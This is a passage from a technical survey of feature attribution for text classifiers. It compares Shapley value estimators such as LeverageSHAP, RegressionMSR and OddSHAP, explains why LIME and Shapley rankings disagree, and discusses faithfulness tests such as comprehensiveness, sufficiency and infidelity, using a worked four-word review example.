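Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many estimators share the same main source of error, which depends on how the method draws masks and how closely an explicit or implicit surrogate matches v(S). When the number of calls m is large, the mean squared error is roughly a constant divided by m, and a better surrogate or sampling rule lowers the constant. Their estimator, EASE, uses some of its calls to choose the surrogate and the sampling rule. They report lower error than existing methods at the same budget.

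LeverageSHAP, by Musco and Witter, changes how KernelSHAP samples masks. KernelSHAP often draws masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything. For a 20-word sentence, about 30% of its draws keep either one word or 19, although only 40 such masks exist. LeverageSHAP draws every size from 1 to 19 equally often, so these masks make up only 11% of its draws. It then adjusts the weights so that the regression still targets the Shapley values. Musco and Witter prove that the regression error is close to the best possible when the number of model calls grows only slightly faster than the number of units.

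In tests on eight tabular datasets, LeverageSHAP's squared error was about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. Much of the total improvement over basic KernelSHAP came from changes the library had already made. On the Communities dataset, which had the largest errors, the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the library version, which pairs masks and avoids repeats, and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP.

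RegressionMSR, by Witter and colleagues, improves the surrogate by fitting a flexible model f, such as a set of decision trees, to the sampled outputs. Fast algorithms can compute the exact Shapley values of such trees. By the linearity axiom, φ_i(v) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(v − f), so the method only estimates the last term, from the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. Fitting the trees on some masks and estimating the last term on others keeps the estimates unbiased, meaning right on average.

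With 40 calls per feature, the tree version's average squared error over eight non-text datasets was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than that of KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than that of LeverageSHAP. These ratios may overstate its advantage, because the model being explained was a random forest for every dataset with at least 30 features, and tree models approximate other tree models well. With few calls per feature, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP.

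*PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions to the KernelSHAP regression. It fits a coefficient for each unit and also for groups of units. A group's coefficient counts only when the whole group is present, and it is then divided equally among the group's members. For the review, the exact fit gives 0.36 to each word of praise, −0.36 to each pair and 0.36 to all three together. "Superb" then gets 0.36 − 0.18 − 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.12.

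Long texts have too many groups of words for this to be practical. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. With paired masks, adding terms for all the word pairs does not change the Shapley estimates, because those terms affect only the even part of v, as Fumagalli and colleagues show.

OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, keeps only terms that can matter and selects a few of them:

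1. It draws paired masks and calls the model on each.
2. It fits decision trees to the outputs and uses ProxySPEX, a tool for finding interactions, to pick out the strongest ones that involve an odd number of units.
3. It fits a regression with one term for each unit and one for each selected interaction.
4. It computes the Shapley values of the fitted function.

Each term in step 3 equals 1 if the mask keeps an even number of the group's units and −1 if it keeps an odd number. For a group of odd size, swapping kept and removed units flips the sign, so the term belongs entirely to the odd part. By default, OddSHAP allows one term for every ten masks. With fewer than ten masks per unit, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

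### The OddSHAP benchmark

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight tasks, with roughly 100 model calls per unit. The table gives the mean squared error in millionths, for five of the 11 estimators:

| Task | Units | Calls | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 14 | 1,440 | 620 | 77 | 80 | 31 | 46 |
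| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | 5,300 | 340 | 0.32 | 13 | 0.51 |
| Images (ViT16) | 16 | 1,705 | 120 | 35 | 38 | 10 | 13 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 110 | 32 | 40 | 300 | 4.2 |
| IL60 | 60 | 5,521 | 130 | 26 | – | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| CG60 | 60 | 5,521 | 140 | 25 | – | 76 | 6.2 |
| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 3,500 | 620 | – | 240 | 58 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2,700,000 | 750,000 | – | 560,000 | 130,000 |

The scores being explained have different scales, so errors can be compared only within a row. PolySHAP, which used groups of up to three units here, has no results for the four largest tasks. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50, followed by RegressionMSR at 2.62.

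OddSHAP's largest advantages were on tabular and synthetic data, where the models being explained were decision trees. On the two neural networks, RegressionMSR had slightly lower error than OddSHAP. For the film reviews, the root mean squared error was about 0.006 for RegressionMSR, 0.007 for OddSHAP, 0.009 for LeverageSHAP and 0.025 for permutation sampling. Most of the improvement on text therefore came from pairing and regression, with much less from the more elaborate surrogates.

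The text task is also very small. Its review excerpts have 14 tokens and so 16,384 possible masks, of which 1,440 calls cover almost 9%. For a 100-token review, even a million calls would cover a negligible share. Using 14 tokens let the researchers compute exact Shapley values as a reference, which is impossible for ordinary reviews. The benchmark provides good evidence about short excerpts but little about long texts.

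Results for another estimator, FFD-RD, suggest that Shapley values may be harder to estimate for text than for tables. FFD-RD assumes that no interaction involves five or more units. It beat OddSHAP on the Cancer dataset, with an error of 0.64, but its error on the film reviews was 1,600, higher than that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to interactions among many units, which they found were active in the neural networks but negligible in the tree models.

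### Choosing a budget and reporting noise

1. **Compute short texts exactly.** Twelve units have only 4,096 masks. Exact values have no seed noise, and they provide a reference for testing the estimators on the same classifier.
2. **Fix the budget in model calls.** Every method should get the same number, including the calls for the full and empty texts. For a 100-word text, 2,000 calls pay for 20 orders in permutation sampling or 999 pairs of masks in KernelSHAP. OddSHAP would have room for 100 interactions.
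3. **Choose the estimator with a pilot.** LeverageSHAP or KernelSHAP with paired masks is a sensible starting point when there are few calls per unit. RegressionMSR and OddSHAP are worth adding at about 40 to 100 calls per unit. The pilot should include the longest texts, since these are the least stable.
4. **Run at least five seeds.** Keep the value function and every other setting the same, and compare all ten pairs of runs.
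5. **Report rank stability and squared error together.** Give Spearman's correlation, the overlap in the top five units and the mean squared difference between runs. Half of that difference estimates the variance of a single run. On texts short enough for exact values, also report the squared error against them, because runs can agree with each other and share the same bias.
6. **Increase the budget or merge the units if the noise is too large.** As with LIME, seed noise should be well below the differences between methods. If more calls are too expensive, use phrases or sentences as the units for every method.
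7. **Average the runs for the final attribution.** Averaging five permutation runs gives the same accuracy as one run with five times as many orders. KernelSHAP's estimates are slightly biased, as Witter and colleagues point out, and averaging does not remove the bias, so one large run is the better use of the same calls.

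## Why two methods rank the same words differently

In the four-word review, LIME with its default settings ranks "funny" above the three words of praise, while the Shapley values rank it below them. Both calculations use the same 16 outputs, and neither contains an error. On a longer text, the same disagreement could come from too few samples, mismatched settings or a real difference between the methods, and the rankings alone don't show which.

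### Measuring the disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 21 counted different top features, 19 counted different signs, 18 counted a different order among the top features, and 16 counted a different order between particular features of interest. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

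Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare only the top k features, chosen by the size of their scores regardless of sign. The table applies all six to the review, where LIME gives 0.036 to each word of praise and 0.107 to "funny", and the Shapley values are 0.12 and 0.10. Here k is 3, and word order breaks ties except in the last row:

| Measure | Definition | LIME and Shapley |
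|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k words found in both lists | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | share found in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share found in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all word pairs in the same order | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two sets of ranks | −1 |

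The correlation of −1 depends on how the software treats ties. If tied words share their average rank, the four words have ranks 3, 3, 3 and 1 under LIME and 2, 2, 2 and 4 under Shapley, so the two rankings are in opposite order. If word order breaks the ties, the ranks become 2, 3, 4, 1 and 1, 2, 3, 4. Spearman's correlation without ties is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words, which gives 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Kendall's τ, in the version that leaves out tied pairs, changes from −1 to 0.

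A feature agreement of 0.67 is the lowest score possible here, because any two sets of three words drawn from four share at least two. For random rankings of n words, the expected feature agreement is k/n and the expected rank agreement is 1/n. Rank agreement is very strict. It is zero here because "funny" moves from last place to first and pushes every other word down by one, even though the three words of praise keep their order.

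None of these measures reflects how far apart the scores are. The Shapley values differ by only 0.02, and if "funny" had scored 0.13 instead of 0.10, the rank correlation would be +1. A comparison should report the gaps between scores alongside the correlations, and treat words as tied when the gap is too small to matter to the user.

### What experiments on text have found

Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to sort news items into four topics. They explained its predictions on 7,600 test texts with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, and set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but the measure is strict, and chance would give only about 0.02. The highest feature agreement was 0.61, between the plain gradient and gradient times input, compared with 0.25 by chance. LIME's rank correlation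 with other methods was around 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was around 0.2 to 0.4.

KernelSHAP's low figure may be partly due to noise. Krishna and colleagues used 500 masks because the scores changed little with more, but KernelSHAP's rankings can still vary widely between seeds even when its scores are stable.

In experiments by Neely and colleagues, how well the methods' rankings agreed depended heavily on the model. On long film reviews, Kendall's τ between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 for a recurrent network and about 0.1 for DistilBERT. On shorter film reviews, τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

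Some of the disagreement on DistilBERT may be numerical error. Grad-SHAP averages the same gradients as Integrated Gradients, but at randomly drawn points on the path. With padding as the only baseline, the two should converge to nearly the same scores. But their τ averaged only 0.48 over the five datasets on DistilBERT, against 0.82 on the recurrent network, so numerical error has probably lowered the other figures for these methods too.

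Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied the effect of k, the number of top-ranked tokens selected. They used LIME, Partition SHAP and four gradient methods to explain a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their measure, agreement@k, is the share of methods that select a token, averaged over all tokens that at least one method selects. For two methods, this equals 0.5 plus half the proportion of selected tokens they share, so two methods with no tokens in common score 0.5 rather than 0.

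LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most, especially at small k, and pairs that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input agreed least. Kamp and colleagues point out that this conflicts with Krishna and colleagues, who found the gradient methods closest to one another. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

- Krishna and colleagues explained a recurrent network, and Kamp and colleagues a transformer.
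- Krishna and colleagues used KernelSHAP, and Kamp and colleagues used Partition SHAP, which computes Owen values.
- Krishna and colleagues ranked words by the size of their scores, while Kamp and colleagues selected the highest scores, which leaves out strongly negative words.

Neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause is still unknown. On images, Krishna and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP. They treated whole regions of each picture as units, and with few units even 100 masks may leave little sampling noise. This result fits the idea that sampling noise made the two methods disagree on text.

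A fixed k may cut off a word that scores almost as high as the last word selected. Kamp and colleagues therefore let k vary by selecting every token that scores above both its neighbours and above the average for the text. Compared with k = 4, this raised agreement on tokens by at most 0.02 for pairs of methods that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input. This small gain is doubtful because the rule selected an average of 7.3 tokens per text for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP, and longer lists overlap more by chance.

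Methods sometimes select different neighbouring words in the same phrase. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), the same three researchers examined two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that LIME, Partition SHAP, the plain gradient and gradient times input all highlighted in some way. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of 1,963 cases, and in 899 of these gradient times input selected "the" or a similar word. Counting a phrase as selected when any of its tokens was selected raised average agreement from 0.61 to 0.69, which means the shared proportion rose from 22% to 38%.

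Larger units also overlap more by chance. Kamp and colleagues give chance levels of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, and agreement appears to exceed chance by more for phrases. However, these levels are for four selected tokens per text, while the agreement scores come from the longer lists that the variable k produces. When they shuffled each method's own scores and applied the variable k, chance agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement is only about 0.03 above these levels for both tokens and phrases, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the methods agree better about phrases.

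### Finding the cause in order

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that define an attribution: the value function, the reference input, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the conservation rule by which methods such as DeepLIFT pass a total back through a network. These choices describe exact methods, but researchers comparing methods on text must also account for sampling noise and for how they turn scores into ranks. The tests below are ordered from least effort to most, and each applies once the earlier ones have found no problem or the researcher has fixed it.

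1. **Sign and ties.** Suppose one attribution gives "not" −0.35 and "funny" 0.30. Ranking by size puts "not" first and ranking by signed score puts "funny" first, so the attribution disagrees with itself. Rank both methods by size, then compare the signs separately. If one method has no signs, as with the L2 norm of a gradient, leave out the sign comparison.

2. **Seed noise and numerical error.** Rerun each method with new seeds, and double the number of steps for Integrated Gradients. If two runs of one method correlate at r₁ and two runs of the other at r₂, noise alone limits the expected correlation between the methods to about √(r₁ × r₂). With r₁ = 0.49 and a second method that has no noise, even identical underlying rankings would correlate at only about 0.7. This rule is approximate for ranks, but it prevents the worst misreadings.

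3. **Score and text units.** Check that both methods explain the same class on the same scale, then recompute both from the stored logits. In the review, Shapley values for probabilities and for log-odds have a rank correlation of −1 with each other, which is as low as the correlation between LIME and Shapley. If the units differ, rerun both methods with whole words or whole phrases. Merging the scores afterwards is not enough.

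4. **Removal operator and baseline.** Run both methods with deletion and again with mask tokens, using the same masks and seeds. This produces four attributions. If the two obtained with deletion resemble each other more than either resembles its own method's result with mask tokens, the operator matters more than the method. For Integrated Gradients, change the baseline and keep everything else the same.

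5. **Weighting of interactions.** Refit both methods' regressions to one stored set of outputs and change only the weights. If the ranking changes, the methods are giving different weights to the same interactions.

6. **Path, conservation rule or software error.** These are the remaining suspects for gradient methods. Run both methods on a classifier that adds up one coefficient per word, and explain its logit. Methods that remove words should return the coefficients of the words present. A method that fails this test has a fault or measures something other than the effect of removing words.

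After the first four steps, the weighting is the only remaining explanation for why LIME and Shapley rank the review's words differently. All the scores are positive, neither calculation has sampling noise, and both use the same probability, words and deletions.

### The weights alone can reverse a ranking

If every word added a fixed amount to the model score regardless of the other words, leave-one-out, exact Shapley values and LIME without a ridge penalty would all return those amounts. Any disagreement between these three methods must therefore come from interactions between words. Comparing a word's leave-one-out score with its effect when it stands alone is a quick test for interactions. The two are equal for "funny" but differ for "superb", so the score for "superb" depends on which texts the method weights most heavily.

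All three regressions below fit the same linear formula to outputs from the same 16 texts. The first uses LIME's default kernel and sampling, the second uses the Shapley weights on the 14 texts that keep one, two or three words, and the third also forces the formula to match the full and empty texts exactly:

| Regression | Each word of praise | "Funny" | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME weights | 0.036 | 0.107 | "funny" |
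| Shapley weights, end points left out | 0.075 | 0.055 | praise |
| Shapley weights, end points matched | 0.120 | 0.100 | praise |

The ranking already reverses in the second row, where the scores are not yet constrained to add up to 0.46. LIME's regression gives 2.3% of the total weight to the two texts without any praise, which show the effect of praise. The second regression gives 9.1% to "funny" alone.

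On longer texts, this test needs almost no extra model calls. The LIME package draws each number of removed words equally often, so its stored masks can be reused to estimate Shapley values. The researcher drops the empty and full texts from the regression, gives each stored mask that keeps s of n words a weight proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), and forces the fit to match the model's outputs on the empty and full texts. Both regressions use the same outputs, so any difference from LIME's ranking comes from the weights and the constraint. Repeating the comparison with a second set of masks shows how much of the difference is noise.

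### Local approximations with different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this account to gradient methods. They show that eight common methods all approximate the model with a linear function, and differ in the altered inputs they consider and in how they measure the error:

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear function has to match |
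|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | input plus vanishingly small random noise | the model's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | input plus larger random noise | the model's slopes |
| C-LIME | input plus random noise | the model's outputs |
| Gradient times input | input scaled by a factor just below 1 | the model's slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | the model's slopes |
| LIME | features removed, with exponential weights | the model's outputs |
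| KernelSHAP | features removed, with Shapley weights | the model's outputs |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | one feature singled out at a time | the model's outputs |

The grouping fits a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The two pairs can disagree even when features do not interact, because only the second pair multiplies slopes by feature values.

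Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the largest error, anywhere in the input space, of the best available linear function. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. For the four-word review, d is 0.12 if the error is the absolute difference between outputs. For example, the leave-one-out scores, with an intercept of 0.86, exactly predict the model's output for all 14 texts that contain a word of praise, but they are wrong by 0.36 for each of the other two.

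The best explanation therefore can't be identified until the neighbourhood is specified. Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement they call model recovery, which is that a method must be able to reproduce the model if the model is itself linear. There is little reason to trust a method on a transformer if it fails on a model this simple. The requirement doesn't help in choosing between LIME and Shapley on the review, however, because the model there is not linear and both methods would reproduce one that was.

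### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an attribution lets a user infer how a model behaves near an input. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

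The theorem also assumes that the feature takes continuous values around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last requirement.

The user sees only the attribution and guesses which of two behaviours the model has, such as an output that rises with the feature or one that falls. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct guess among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest among all models with the second. The theorem shows that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, and a coin flip already achieves equality.

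Two models with one feature can give that feature the same score but behave differently near the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises as 2x up to x = 0.75 and then falls as 3 − 2x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both, even though the first model is rising near the input and the second is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every local behaviour and every possible score, some model in the class has both.

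Other papers summarise this result loosely. The theorem is about methods that satisfy its requirements and does not compare them with one another, but Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement unavoidable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents it as a limit on linear approximations of models with many linear pieces, but it holds with only two pieces outside the neighbourhood. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but is a separate result about rankings that change when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rely on different ones.

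The main theorem also describes the worst case, so it leaves open how well attributions do on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature's value would increase the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The experiments included no text models, and their version of LIME added random noise to features instead of removing them.

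The theorem does not directly cover a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features, but only to those with more than a few values. The review still has a similar problem, because a second classifier that always adds 0.12 for each word of praise and 0.10 for "funny" has the same Shapley values as the original. Deleting "superb" lowers the second classifier's output by 0.12 but leaves the original's unchanged, so a user who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether deleting the word will change the output.

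As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question and testing it directly on the model. This can take many calls when features are continuous. They estimate that a sensitivity check on ten features takes roughly 20,000. For text it may take very few. Checking whether deleting "superb" changes the output takes two calls, one with the word and one without.

### Is disagreement a defect?

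Krishna and colleagues regard disagreement as a serious practical problem, and their user study supports this. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network trained on COMPAS. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose which explanation to rely on by the method's theory or publication date, by intuition, or by a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. People who choose by intuition select for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them and only two proposed measuring fidelity.

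Kamp and colleagues suggest that agreement between methods could serve as a cautious proxy for faithfulness. In science, a result is more likely to be correct if different means confirm it, so a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be the unfaithful one. On this basis, they suspect that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are unfaithful. The argument holds only if the methods' errors are independent, and they acknowledge that some methods may agree by design. LIME and Partition SHAP both remove words and run the same model on what remains, so the model's response to broken sentences could distort both results in the same way.

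How much two methods agree can also depend on how the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models that lets developers control how much different methods' explanations disagree. This may be useful when building a new system, but it changes the model being explained and can't show which explanation of an existing model was right.

The opposing view is that the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, because choosing a method means choosing assumptions. The review supports this view. Leave-one-out correctly shows that deleting "superb" has no effect, and the Shapley value correctly divides the total of 0.46 among the words, so there is no benefit in making the two methods' numbers equal.

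This defence works only if someone can name the question and check the answer. Seed noise, explaining the wrong class and accidentally changing the baseline are defects, even though each could pass for a difference in perspective. A well-defined number may also not be what the user wanted to know. Few people reading a highlighted review want an average over all the orders in which its words could appear. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a single explanation of this kind provides no information about a complex model unless one can assume that the model's decision function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. If so, the problem would remain even if every method agreed.

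When two methods rank the same words differently, the disagreement is a defect if it disappears once the researcher removes the noise or matches the settings. Disagreement that remains after both steps reflects interactions in the model, so it is sensible to report both rankings and explain what each one measures.

### Why averaging doesn't settle it

Averaging runs of one method reduces seed noise, but averaging different methods gives results that are hard to interpret. For the review, the average of the LIME and Shapley scores is 0.078 for each word of praise and 0.104 for "funny". These averages don't predict the effect of deleting a word, and they add up to 0.34 instead of 0.46. Averaging the ranks gives all four words 2.5, although neither method ties all four.

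The result also depends on which methods are in the average. If the scores for each word on its own (0.36 for each word of praise and 0.10 for "funny") are averaged with the original pair, the words of praise rank first, at 0.17 against 0.10. If leave-one-out is included instead, "funny" stays first, at 0.10 against 0.05. A team could therefore get either ranking by choosing different methods, and including several methods similar to LIME would count nearly the same answer several times.

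An average of Shapley values under two removal operators is easier to defend because it has a definite meaning. By the linearity axiom, it equals the Shapley values of the average of the two value functions. It can still hide that a word matters when words are deleted but not when they are replaced with mask tokens, so the separate results need to appear beside it.

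## Scoring attributions by deleting or keeping words

If two rankings still differ once the settings match and the noise is small, the researcher can test each one by deleting its top-ranked words, or keeping only those words, and recording how the model's score changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard tests for a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages supporting each label. The tests first applied to rationales, which are snippets that a model selects as evidence. To cover attributions as well, DeYoung and colleagues treat the k highest-scoring tokens as the rationale. If N is the whole text and T_k is the set of its k top-ranked words, then:

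comprehensiveness(k) = v(N) − v(N without T_k)

sufficiency(k) = v(N) − v(T_k)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure a fall in the model's score. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the top words are deleted, and a high value is good because it means the model relied on those words. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top words are kept, so despite the name, a low value is good because those words alone nearly preserve the score. Either measure can be negative if the score rises after words are removed.

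Running the tests takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and fix the predicted class.
2. Sort the words by signed attribution, from the most positive to the most negative.
3. For each k, delete the top k words, run the model and subtract the new score from the original. This gives comprehensiveness.
4. For each k, keep only the top k words in their original order, run the model and subtract again. This gives sufficiency.
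5. Average over the values of k and then over texts, and repeat everything with many random orders.

The sign of each attribution matters in step 2. If words are sorted by absolute value, a strongly negative word such as "not" could be deleted first. The score would then rise, and an accurate attribution would get a negative comprehensiveness. A method that gives no signs, such as the L2 norm of the gradient, can't avoid this problem and may do badly for that reason alone.

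The tests also need a value for k. DeYoung and colleagues first set it to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. To avoid depending on one threshold, they also averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They call this average the AOPC, or area over the perturbation curve, after a measure that Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced for images:

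AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [v(N) − v(N without T_k)], for k from 0 to L

L is the number of removal steps. Samek and colleagues ranked small blocks of pixels and replaced the top 100, about 16% of each image, with random values. They also tested a random order as a control, and a gradient-based ranking did worse than it on one of their three datasets.

Published AOPC values are hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. DeYoung and colleagues divide by six, counting k = 0 as a step, while Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, divide by five. The divisor cannot change how methods rank, but it changes their scores. Percentages also work poorly on short texts. In a 16-token sentence, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so software that rounds up counts the same one-token deletion twice.

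### The tests on the four-word review

LIME with its default settings ranks "funny" first in the four-word review, and the Shapley values rank it last. Word order breaks the ties among the three words of praise, but any other rule would give the same results because these words are interchangeable. The full review scores 0.96.

| Top words deleted or kept | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: Shapley | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: Shapley |
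|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Averaged over three steps, the Shapley ranking scores better on both tests. If the researcher stops after two, LIME scores better on comprehensiveness, 0.10 to 0, because a remaining word of praise can replace the words deleted under the Shapley ranking. When exactly two words are kept, LIME also scores better on sufficiency, since "funny" and "brilliant" preserve the full score. If the researcher uses ERASER's percentages and rounds up, four of the five steps involve one word and the fifth involves two. LIME then scores better on comprehensiveness, 0.10 to 0, but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.29 to the Shapley ranking's 0.10.

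Changing the scale also reverses the result. If the tests record log-odds instead of probabilities, average comprehensiveness is 1.36 for LIME's ranking and 0.92 for the Shapley ranking. The sufficiency figures are 0.92 and 1.36 respectively, so LIME's ranking does better on both tests over the same three steps. The scale used for scoring therefore belongs in the report, along with the scale that the methods explained.

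A random ranking of the words averages 0.08 on each test. Both methods do better than this on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better. A random ranking often puts one word of praise and "funny" near the top, and those two words are enough to restore the full score. Neither method is designed to rank such pairs first.

### Decision flips and rank correlations

Some tests track only changes in the predicted class. The simplest deletes the top-ranked word and checks whether the class changes. Another deletes words in rank order and reports the fraction removed before the class changes, or 1 if it never does. These tests suit a system that uses only the predicted label, not its probability.

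Tests that check whether deleting words changes the predicted label often fail to separate two methods. In the four-word review, the positive probability never falls below 0.50, so no order of deletion turns the prediction negative. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) reports that deleting the top word changed a sentiment classifier's label in at most 26.4% of texts, whichever method chose the word. For the other texts, every method scores zero on the one-word test.

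Correlation tests use more of the ranking. One deletes each word separately and correlates the resulting drops in the model's score with the words' attributions. Another starts from an empty text, adds words from least to most important, and checks whether the score rises steadily. Zhou and Shah found that random rankings did best on this second test, with a correlation of 0.599, while LIME scored 0.342. They concluded that the test is fundamentally flawed.

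A small change in the test's definition may affect the result. Zhou and Shah correlated only the order of the steps with the probabilities, while Chan and colleagues used a similar test but correlated the attribution values. In their test, real attributions beat random ones in about 74% of comparisons. The models and datasets also differed, so the formula may not be the only cause, but researchers should run any correlation test on random attributions before using it to choose a method.

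### Infidelity

Doubling every attribution leaves the ranking unchanged, and so leaves comprehensiveness and sufficiency unchanged too. Infidelity tests the values themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the expected squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

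Here x is the input, f is the model, φ is the attribution and I is a random change to the input. For word deletion, the predicted fall in the model's score is the sum of the deleted words' attributions. The researcher deletes a random set of words, subtracts the actual fall from the predicted one and squares the result. The researcher then averages these squares over many random sets, and a lower average is better.

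The distribution of I is a choice, and it can decide the winner. These are the infidelities for the four-word review:

| Words deleted | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| every non-empty set, equally often | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| all four together | 0.130 | 0.060 | 0 |

All three columns describe the same classifier with the same 16 outputs. Leave-one-out is perfect for single deletions because its scores are the effects of those deletions. The Shapley values are perfect when all four words are deleted because they add up to the total of 0.46. LIME does best when every set counts equally.

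Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Leave-one-out minimises infidelity for deletions of single features, and the plain gradient minimises it as changes to single features shrink towards zero. Shapley values minimise it when the deletions follow the Shapley weights. The weight for deleting everything is infinite, which forces the scores to sum to the resulting change in the model's output. Interpreting an infidelity figure therefore requires knowing the distribution of deletions used to compute it.

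A plain gradient is a slope, so the researcher has to multiply it by the change in the input to predict a change in the output. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing slopes separately from predicted changes, because the two describe different aspects of the model.

### When a method has already run the test

A method has an advantage if it runs the model on the same altered texts as the test. Leave-one-out, for example, always gets a perfect correlation on the test that deletes each word separately, and when there are two classes, no other method can do better at changing the label with one deletion. Zhou and Shah point out that anyone who accepts those tests as measures of quality will therefore find other methods hard to justify.

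They extend the argument to comprehensiveness and sufficiency by searching for the ranking of words that scores best on the difference between the two, averaged over every k from 0 to the length of the text. The search tries each word in first place, keeps the most promising candidates, tries every remaining word in second place, and so on. The beam size is the number of candidates kept at each step. With a beam size of 1, a 19-word sentence has 190 candidate extensions and takes up to 380 model calls, since each extension needs one text with the top words deleted and one with only those words kept.

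Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using movie-review sentences with an average of 19 words, a beam size of 100 and plain deletion:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
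| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

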